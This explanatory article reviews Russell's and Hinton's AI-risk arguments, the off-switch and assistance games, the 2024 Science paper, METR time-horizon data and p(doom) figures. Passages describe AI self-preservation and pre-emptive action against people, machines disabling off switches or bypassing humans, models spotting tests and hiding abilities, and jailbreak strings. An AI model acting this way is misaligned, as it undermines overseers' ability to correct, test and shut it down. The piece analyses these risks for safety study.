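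Russell thought the same money kept companies developing AI even when their leaders were afraid of it. He told the news agency AFP that month that he believed the head of every main AI company wanted to "disarm" but could not do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. By July he was calling this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped.

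The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. Russell also said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, want to stop if everyone else agrees to. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would carry on even after all its rivals had stopped. If the companies would really stop, they need only an assurance that the others have stopped too, which inspectors could provide, but if they would cheat, they need to face penalties as well. Either way, someone needs authority over all of them, and Russell concluded that governments had to step in.

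Russell was therefore criticizing governments when he told AFP at a summit in New Delhi that letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty", although Bove's headline blamed executives. The odds of extinction that he attributes to the companies' leaders, anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, are guesses, unlike the known odds of 17 percent for a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. One of those leaders told him that governments would not act until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded that as the best case.

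### Fixed objectives and copied goals

Russell's technical argument begins with machines that pursue a fixed objective, the approach he had criticised in *Human Compatible*. In the July talk, he gave the example of an AI that prevents climate change by eliminating people, which is much like the example Hinton used later. Fixed objectives worked well in laboratories because the machines could do little. In an interview that InternetUA summarised in October 2026, he described a robot that can only move around a laboratory and greet visitors. Its designers can foresee nearly everything it might do when they tell it to go to the lift, but they can't do that for a system that acts in the wider world.

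Russell argued that training language models to imitate people, instead of to achieve a single result, had made this problem worse. People write to get things they want. By Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, a system that learns to reproduce their writing will probably come to resemble the process that produced it, and that process has goals. The model would then pursue human goals for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. Russell pointed to chatbots that had tried to persuade users to marry them, "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal".

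This argument has a gap. To predict what people write, a model has to represent their goals, but it doesn't have to adopt them, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anybody. A model also learns from millions of people whose goals conflict, and Russell did not explain which of those goals it would adopt. But the gap matters less once a model can act. If it plays a person who wants revenge while it has access to somebody's email account, the damage is the same whether or not the goal is its own.

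Russell has since extended the argument to self-preservation. Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026) reported his warning that systems trained on human data could learn to preserve themselves and take "pre-emptive" action against people. Hinton warns of the same danger, but in his explanation a system protects itself as a subgoal, because it can't finish its task otherwise. If self-preservation is only a subgoal, it should stop when survival no longer helps with the task, whereas a system that learned the habit from people might keep it up anyway. Better training data would help with habits copied from people, but would do little about a subgoal that any competent planner could work out for itself.

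By 2026 developers were also training reasoning models with what Gardels calls "verified rewards", which a model receives when its answer passes a check. According to Gardels, such models relentlessly pursue an objective. If Russell is right, they could combine the faults of both methods, because they would have goals copied from people as well as a fixed target.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

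In 2024 Russell still proposed the remedy he had given in *Human Compatible*, a machine that is uncertain about what people want. He and his colleagues describe this mathematically as an assistance game, with at least one human player and one machine. All the players get the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the human might want, and revises these probabilities as it observes what she does, including what she asks for and what she leaves alone. Russell said in July that a machine that solves this game will defer to people, will leave alone the parts of the world it isn't sure about, and in the extreme case will let people switch it off.

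The last of these is the hardest to get from an ordinary machine, since, as Russell likes to say, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses when a machine would let a human switch it off. A machine considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

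Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being good for the human, worth +4, and 0.4 to it being bad, worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 on average, and switching itself off is also worth 0. If the machine waits and the human judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. The machine does better by leaving the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

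But the human may choose wrongly, with probability *e*. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 2.4(1 − *e*) − 2.4*e*, or 2.4(1 − 2*e*). This is positive as long as she is right more than half the time, so a very unsure machine will defer even to a poor judge.

If the machine is instead 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 6 = 3.5, and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.1*e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is below 0.3/4.1, or about 7 percent. This limit falls further as the machine becomes surer.

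| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Machine waits if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2.4 − 4.8*e* | 50% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 − 4.1*e* | about 7% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 − 4.02*e* | about 1.5% |

Sometimes the machine is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The danger comes from an overconfident machine. Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being good, but the machine estimates 95 percent, and the human errs 10 percent of the time. The machine acts at once, with a true expected value of 0, when waiting for her decision would have been worth 1.92. It acts without her in the kind of case where she was needed, and its own calculation does not reveal the mistake.

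Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with too much uncertainty defers more but is less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of options the machine has. A company in a race would be tempted to build the more confident machine. They also noted that if the machine can learn what people want from another source, it may have reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

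Russell told his audience in July that further problems appear when the human can't see everything the machine sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gave an example that November. A person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, but the machine doesn't. The machine knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one, but she doesn't. The wrong code does little harm on the new version but crashes the computer on the old one. If the machine always asks first, the pair can average a payoff of at most 1. If it runs code for the old version without asking, and asks only about code for the new version, they average 1.75. So under the best policy, the machine sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person for her own benefit. The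 paper also showed that giving the person more information, the obvious remedy, can make the machine defer *less*.

All these results assume that the machine's only aim is to benefit the human, though it is uncertain what would benefit her. Nobody knows how to give a language model that aim reliably. Russell acknowledged that researchers were not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of these machines instead, and that they still had to deal with human irrationality and with preferences that a machine might manipulate. He was pleased that an assistance-game solver could work out what a player of the video game Minecraft was building and help with it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes work of this kind in an environment with about 10^400 possible goals, though all of them are things to build out of blocks.

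*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by Thornley for an off switch that does not depend on uncertainty. The agent would have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown even if it were certain of its goal. In November 2026 Russell again proposed machines that stay uncertain about their goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He added that when the machines lack information, they should put humanity's interests above those of an individual user.

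### Red lines and passenger birds

Since assistance games were not ready, Russell also proposed rules for the systems that companies were already building. He still thought that nobody could define safety precisely enough to prove it, so he asked developers to prove instead that a system would not cross certain red lines. These included copying itself and breaking into other computers, which he had warned about in his Senate testimony, and advising terrorists on biological weapons. He wanted the proof before release, with a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch as backups. For the same reasons, he supported a California safety bill that year.

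Russell didn't trust lawsuits to hold companies responsible after the harm was done. A few days before the Paris interview, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had shut down computers around the world. He guessed the damage at $100 billion, give or take a factor of ten, and noted that the company's contract limited its liability to refunding the price of the software.

Companies objected that they could not comply, because nobody can make a high-confidence statement about what a large language model will never do. They warned that if governments demanded one, China would take over the world. Russell answered with an imagined history of aviation in which an industry, instead of designing aeroplanes, bred larger and larger birds until they could carry passengers. The breeders apply for a licence, and the regulator points out that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping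 them in the ocean. The breeders reply that they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and that nobody can guarantee how a bird will behave. Russell considers that a reason to refuse the licence. He said the difficulty is the companies' problem and "not the human race's problem", because they chose a technology that they don't understand.

The story is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, but it leaves out what people might have to give up. Readers know that aeroplanes work, so they lose nothing by giving up on birds. In 2024 nobody had a well-understood technology that could do what language models did. Russell favoured probabilistic programming, in which engineers build a system from explicit statements about what is likely, but he thought it might take 20 years to succeed. He also suggested restricting AI to choosing the next valid step in a mathematical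 proof. Such a system could not lie or manipulate people, and he thought it might still be enormously valuable. Neither idea would replace a general-purpose assistant soon.

Russell's comparison with medicines, which he had already used in 2023, supports his case less than he wanted. Drug regulators accept evidence from trials and often approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. By that standard, thorough testing might be enough for AI. Russell replies that testing AI doesn't work. GPT-4 was tested extensively before its release, but users soon found short strings of characters that made it do what its developers had trained it not to do. His own group made 20 or 30 invisible changes to a picture of the Eiffel Tower and got a model to answer questions it should have refused. A system that can plan may also notice that it is being tested and hide what it can do. A drug can't do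 that, which is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence about AI than about drugs.

That evidence isn't possible for every red line. Russell wanted the lines to be clear enough for a computer to detect violations automatically. Copying a program is a definite operation, so a computer can detect it and perhaps block it. But whether a paragraph about viruses amounts to advice for a terrorist depends on what it means and who is reading, and nobody knows how to state that as a theorem.

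Russell expected some developers to ignore the rules, so he wanted the hardware to enforce them. He proposed proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it follows the rules, and the computer runs the program only after checking the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but somebody still has to find it, and billions of existing chips would run the program without checking. In November 2026 he was still calling for locks built into chips, but his reason was now that anybody can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. He also wanted a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

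His demands became firmer over the same period. In Paris he had said that companies should stop until they knew how to control what they were building. In October 2025 he signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely, according to the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He also said in the interview that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

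The following September, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), Amodei proposed that the industry slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. Russell criticised the proposal because a company that slows down can still release a system without showing that it is safe. He wanted governments to certify each model before its release, as they do passenger aircraft. If regulators applied the standard of proof he asked for in 2024, no leading language model would be certified, so his proposal was much stricter than Amodei's.

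## The joint Science paper of May 2024, and the record of progress since

Russell and Hinton differed about dates and remedies, but in 2024 they backed the same plan. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments and companies were preparing too slowly for AI systems that might soon outperform people in many fields. Both men were among its 25 authors. *Science* published the paper on 20 May, the day before the second international summit on AI safety opened in Seoul.

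The authors wanted the Seoul summit to achieve more than the first summit, held at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer who co-wrote the paper, said it was time to move from "vague proposals to concrete commitments", according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

### What 25 authors could agree on

Three of the authors had won the Turing Award: Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. LeCun was not an author. Others came from outside computer science, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics who had died that March. The university's press release described them as the first group so large and international to agree on policy priorities for advanced AI. Their range shows that people in several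 countries and disciplines shared the concern, but not how common it was, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

Russell called it a consensus paper, although he and his co-authors wrote in the abstract that there was no consensus about how extreme risks from AI arise or how to manage them. They also did not know how long it would take to develop the abilities that AI still lacked, or whether technical work could make it safe in time. They agreed that people should prepare anyway, because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Hinton, who had a forecast, and Russell, who declined to give one, could both sign a statement like that. The comparison is less obvious than they made it sound, because they also expected AI to help cure diseases and raise living standards, and strict rules that came too early could delay those benefits.

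Most of the dangers in the paper also appear in Hinton's and Russell's own warnings. But the authors described one way of losing control that doesn't require a machine to seek power. If AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that pays people to check every AI decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Governments and armies will face similar pressure. Each cuts back on checking, and people put AI in critical roles. How strong this pressure is depends on who the mistakes hurt. A company whose AI harms strangers has less reason to keep its checkers than a bank whose AI loses the bank's own money.

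### A tenfold rise each year

The authors cited three growth rates as evidence that AI was advancing quickly. Investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient.

Multiplying these rates, which the authors did not do, gives an idea of the overall pace. Three times the money, spent on chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar, buys 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times the computing. If each unit of computing also achieves what 2.5 units did a year earlier, the new training run has 4.2 × 2.5 = 10.5 times what researchers call the "effective compute" of the old one.

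Effective compute measures what goes into training, and a model's abilities do not grow in proportion to it. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that a language model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so 10.5 times the effective compute would reduce the error by about 11 percent. Nobody could predict what a model with 11 percent less error would be able to do. The 10.5 figure also leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions, which became much more important soon after the paper appeared.

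The figure for algorithms is the weakest of the three because it comes from a study of image recognition, not language. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, later tested language models directly. They trained small models using different combinations of designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same ability. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better designs for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year, and the product of the three rates falls from 10.5 to about 8. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, so the largest models may have gained more or less.

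The paper estimated that technology companies had enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. It cited Google's parent company, Alphabet, which held $113.8 billion at the end of 2022, while estimates for training GPT-4 ranged from $50 million to more than $100 million. If spending kept tripling every year, it would grow 100-fold in about 4 years and 1,000-fold in a little over 6. By this reckoning, companies could have kept up the pace from their own reserves until some time between 2028 and 2030, and would then have needed revenue or outside investors.

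### What they asked for

The authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. By their estimate, only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. They wanted the money to go to problems such as detecting when a system gives false but convincing answers and understanding what happens inside a network. The target is close to Hinton's figure of 30 percent of researchers, and companies could likewise meet it by relabeling ordinary work as safety work.

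"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" mainly proposes regulating AI through rules that take effect automatically when it reaches certain capabilities. If progress is fast, strict requirements apply soon, and if it slows, they relax. People who disagree about forecasts can therefore still agree on the rules. But it is hard to detect when AI has reached one of these capabilities. According to the paper, a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. A model that doesn't show the ability in a test may show it in a slightly different setting, or after somebody adds tools to it.

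Partly for that reason, they put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Aviation and medical-device companies already make such cases. The government would set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts to examine the argument and hold the developer liable if its claims turned out to be false. A safety case is a looser standard than the mathematical proof Russell was asking for that summer, and language models have a better chance of meeting it. It also puts little burden on developers of weak systems, since it is easy to show that a model is safe when it can't do much.

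For exceptionally capable systems, the authors wanted governments to be ready to license development, limit the systems' autonomy, and halt development if worrying abilities appeared. Companies would have to protect such systems against hackers working for foreign states. The authors also called for whistleblower protections and for outside auditors to have full access to a model from the start of its development. Until laws were ready, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments stating what they would do if a model turned out to have a particular dangerous ability.

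All this requires regulators with money and expertise. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, had a budget of $10 million a year, against $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, according to the University of Oxford's press release. Russell told the university, "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." This is hard to check as a count of rules, and AI companies already had to obey general laws on privacy and fraud. European governments gave final approval to the EU's AI Act the day after the paper appeared. But Russell had a point about the United States, where a health inspector can close a sandwich shop before anybody falls ill, while AI companies could release a model without any agency's approval.

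Both men backed other joint texts that year. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with endorsements from Hinton, Russell and Bengio. The employees asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. Russell also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March, participants agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and Hinton signed their statement. In Venice in September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. Many of the same people contributed to the *Science* paper and the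 Dialogues, so these texts are not independent signs that concern was spreading.

### Tasks that take a person a week

Two and a half years later, there is much better evidence about the speed of AI progress. Some of the most useful comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed measuring a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve for each model showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

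On such a curve, the odds of success are (*H*/*t*)^*b*, where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The odds are even when *t* equals *H*, and a model can be unreliable on tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but succeeded only 80 percent of the time on 25-minute tasks, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR released the figures. That rate is odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^*b* = 4 and *b* is about 0.8. The same formula gives GPT-5 a success rate of about 26 percent on a task that takes a person eight hours.

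Time horizons have grown quickly since. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) gives the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

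| Model | Release | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Models from 2024 and 2025 pointed to a doubling every three and a half months, as *METR Time Horizons* explained, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the latest results, which is tenfold growth a year. The similarity to the 10.5 calculated from the *Science* paper is a coincidence, because that figure measures growth in computing rather than in the length of tasks.

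METR's estimate of the growth rate in time horizons is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would also affect the growth rate.

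Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress of earlier years look faster than it was, but it doesn't account for the gains since 2025, which started from task lengths above 30 minutes.

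### Real research and open problems

Test tasks are tidier than most real work. OpenAI's researchers give some of their work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October 2026 without help, up from 23 percent in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed three times out of four at writing the code that runs finished models.

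These figures look surprisingly low beside METR's. If GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of 40 hours and its success falls with task length as GPT-5's did, it should complete about 89 percent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at about half that rate on real tasks of similar length. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of success. Researchers also decide which tasks to hand over, and they probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve. But another METR study found a similar gap. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 test in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed automatic tests.

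AI has improved most where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability and found that progress on three sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, mainly in programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which gives models five attempts at an unusual programming problem and no outside tools. That setup is unlike most of the tasks developers train models on.

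METR's latest tests included work that calls for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, a system that can finish a week of programming may still be poor at judging which programming is worth doing.

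In mathematics, however, AI has progressed beyond what a time horizon can measure, because it has solved some problems that no human had managed to solve. OpenAI has announced results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and the theory of computation. In December 2026 the company said that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, according to a headline in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The conjecture is that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, so one counterexample would refute it.

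Language models' solutions to long-standing open problems are strong evidence that they can do more than repeat what people have written. The solutions are weaker evidence of general ability, because a program can check a proof, whereas success in running a company or choosing a scientific question is harder to judge or takes years to become clear.

### Russell's doubt about scaling

Russell guessed in 2024 that enlarging language models would stop producing large gains. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes figures on how well the company's models predict text at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. These figures are directly relevant to Russell's guess.

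The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers show the model the first three words and record the probability *p* it gave to "chocolate". They calculate −ln *p*, do the same for every other word or part of a word in a large body of text, and take the average. OpenAI tested its models on some of its own computer code that they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model with groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Since e^(−0.91) is 0.40, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next word or part of a word a probability of 40 percent, compared with 37 percent for GPT-3.5 and 47 percent for the recent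 model. Small improvements in prediction can evidently accompany very large differences in what a model can do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model. This seems to support Russell, but the plateau may have been specific to OpenAI. Citing an analysis by METR, Techkoll reported that Anthropic's loss kept falling during the same period, although the two companies used different data, so their scores are not directly comparable.

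AI kept improving during those years anyway, because developers had found another source of gains in reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, a model tries to solve problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability, and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149. Russell was therefore right that size alone was not enough. But the companies added reinforcement learning to language models instead of replacing those models, which makes his suggestion that they were a detour look less likely.

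Pretraining loss then began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. According to Techkoll, other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

The cause is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. On this view, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up and will not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. General measures of capability also show no matching jump in early 2026. Researchers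 at METR suggest that models differ in how well they work through a problem in a long written answer, an ability that raises test scores but that pretraining loss does not capture.

This evidence doesn't show whether the improvement in 2026 came from making models bigger. OpenAI did not publish how much computing each model used, and Raschka says he would like to see the same graph with computing on the horizontal axis. The improvement could have come from better data, which was also the main source of gains in Patel and Han's experiments. If so, that would answer one of Russell's reasons for expecting a plateau, the shortage of good text, because developers who can't find more text can still choose and prepare it better. His wider doubt remains, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, a growing number of researchers consider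 language models a dead end and want new designs. But Russell's guess of a plateau was wrong about AI as a whole, and he has since dropped the claim that these models face a formal limit.

### The two forecasts

Bengio and colleagues asked leaders to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people "across many critical domains" by the end of the 2030s. By December 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that no person could and was doing a good part of the routine work in its own development. The possibility is harder to dismiss than it was in 2024. However, Bengio and colleagues claimed only that this was possible, so even a complete halt in progress until 2040 would not strictly prove them wrong.

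Hinton gave even odds that AI would become smarter than people between about 2028 and 2043, so it is too early to judge his forecast. The trend in task length makes the early part of his range look more plausible than it did when he gave it. If task lengths keep growing tenfold a year from 40 hours in November 2026, they will reach 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work, in November 2028. If the realistic starting point is instead 3 hours, as OpenAI's figures on research tasks suggest, they will reach 4,000 hours only about 13 months later.

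That calculation assumes the trend will continue, and it will be difficult to check whether it does. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and few people will take a test that lasts two years. Its researchers already rely on estimates for the longest tasks. There is also no trend to extend for judgement. Designing new tests requires it, and the models' designs were of no use to METR's staff. Someone who thinks being "smarter than people" requires good judgement can accept every measurement so far and still expect AI to reach that point late in Hinton's range or after it.

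Bengio and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that AI was already speeding up AI research by helping to write programs and design chips. One of them, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, said in the press release that a breakthrough in self-improving AI could happen "any month". Progress since then looks more gradual. In early November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America.

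Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people draw from this study. Davidson considers the evidence strong that AI will soon be able to do all the research needed to improve AI, and moderate that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The second conclusion requires each improvement in AI to lead to another at least as quickly, even without more computing power.

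A simpler explanation for much of the speed-up may be that large-scale reinforcement learning gave OpenAI and Anthropic one boost each, with Anthropic's coming later. The blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's models separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. If AI were accelerating its own development, the pace should keep rising, but so far each company's progress has been roughly steady before and after its one jump. A second jump at either company would count against this explanation, and the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss could be the start of one.

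### From speed to danger

Fast progress supports the claim that people have little time to prepare, but it can't show that AI is dangerous. A system could prove theorems very quickly and never resist its owners. Hinton's and Russell's arguments about subgoals and badly chosen objectives would be no stronger or weaker if AI took a century to arrive. Speed matters because safety research and legislation take time. If a model's abilities grow tenfold while a legislature debates one bill, the rules may be out of date when they take effect.

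Some people building AI now draw the same conclusion. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called in September 2026 for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In November he proposed that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This is close to the automatic triggers in the *Science* paper, but it relies on pretraining loss instead of a list of dangerous abilities.

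Loss may be the wrong number to cap. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which a company at the limit could use to keep making its models more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect using models with public weights. Among models with the same loss, capability still grew 52 percent as fast as among the best public models. If the leading companies are similar, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

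The most relevant evidence about danger concerns whether models can recognise when their behaviour is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned that an advanced system might behave well only while people were testing it. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit and two colleagues used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly good at telling the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test may behave just as well when it believes the situation is real, but its developers can no longer take a good result as proof of that. They will need evidence from ordinary use or from inside the network.

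## Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, and what surveys of researchers show

Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent" chance that AI will end in disaster is among the most quoted parts of his warning. People in the field call such a number a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The exact outcome and period vary from speaker to speaker, and in Hinton's case from one interview to the next.

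### From a question session to the headlines

In June 2024 Hinton took questions at METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. He said he thought the existential risk was above 50 percent, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He offered 10 to 20 percent as a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know". The figure above 50 percent is his independent impression, the probability he would give from his own reasoning alone, while 10 to 20 percent is an all-things-considered estimate, which allows for the views of others.

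Hinton attached no period to either number, but the larger one must cover a long time. At Oxford that February, he had given AI only an even chance of surpassing people within 20 years, and most of the existential danger he describes comes from AI that has surpassed them. In June, BNN Bloomberg (2024) quoted him giving a "50-50 chance" that AI would become more intelligent than people. Readers could easily mistake this for a 50 percent chance of disaster.

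In late December, Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor who was guest-editing BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme, asked Hinton on air whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. "Not really," Hinton said, and gave 10 to 20 percent. Javid remarked that he was going up, and Hinton replied, "If anything." The Guardian reported the interview on 27 December in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), and wrote that the estimate covered the next three decades.

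Hinton had given the same range six months earlier, so the Guardian's headline reported a change that had not happened. The mistake was partly understandable, because Hinton had suggested 10 percent to governments in February, a range that reaches 20 percent sounds higher, and he partly accepted Javid's remark by saying "if anything". Three days after the Guardian's report, Macao News (2024) wrote that he had "upped" his prediction from 10 percent to as much as 20. Leaving out the lower end of the range made it look as if his estimate had doubled.

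In a 2025 interview with CBS, Hinton gave a 10 to 20 percent chance "that these things will take over", and added that it was "just a wild guess", TechSpot reported. He had earlier given the same range for human extinction, although a takeover should be more likely because people could survive one.

Other writers repeated the larger number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how much a society should pay to reduce the risk, lists Hinton at about 50 percent and takes its estimates from a campaign website. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him at "more than 50 percent". It correctly calls this a personal estimate but leaves out the 10 to 20 percent he gave with it.

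| Date | Source of the figure | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hinton, as a suggestion for governments | 10% | Extinction | 20 years |
| June 2024 | Hinton at METR, from his own reasoning | Above 50% | Existential threat | None given |
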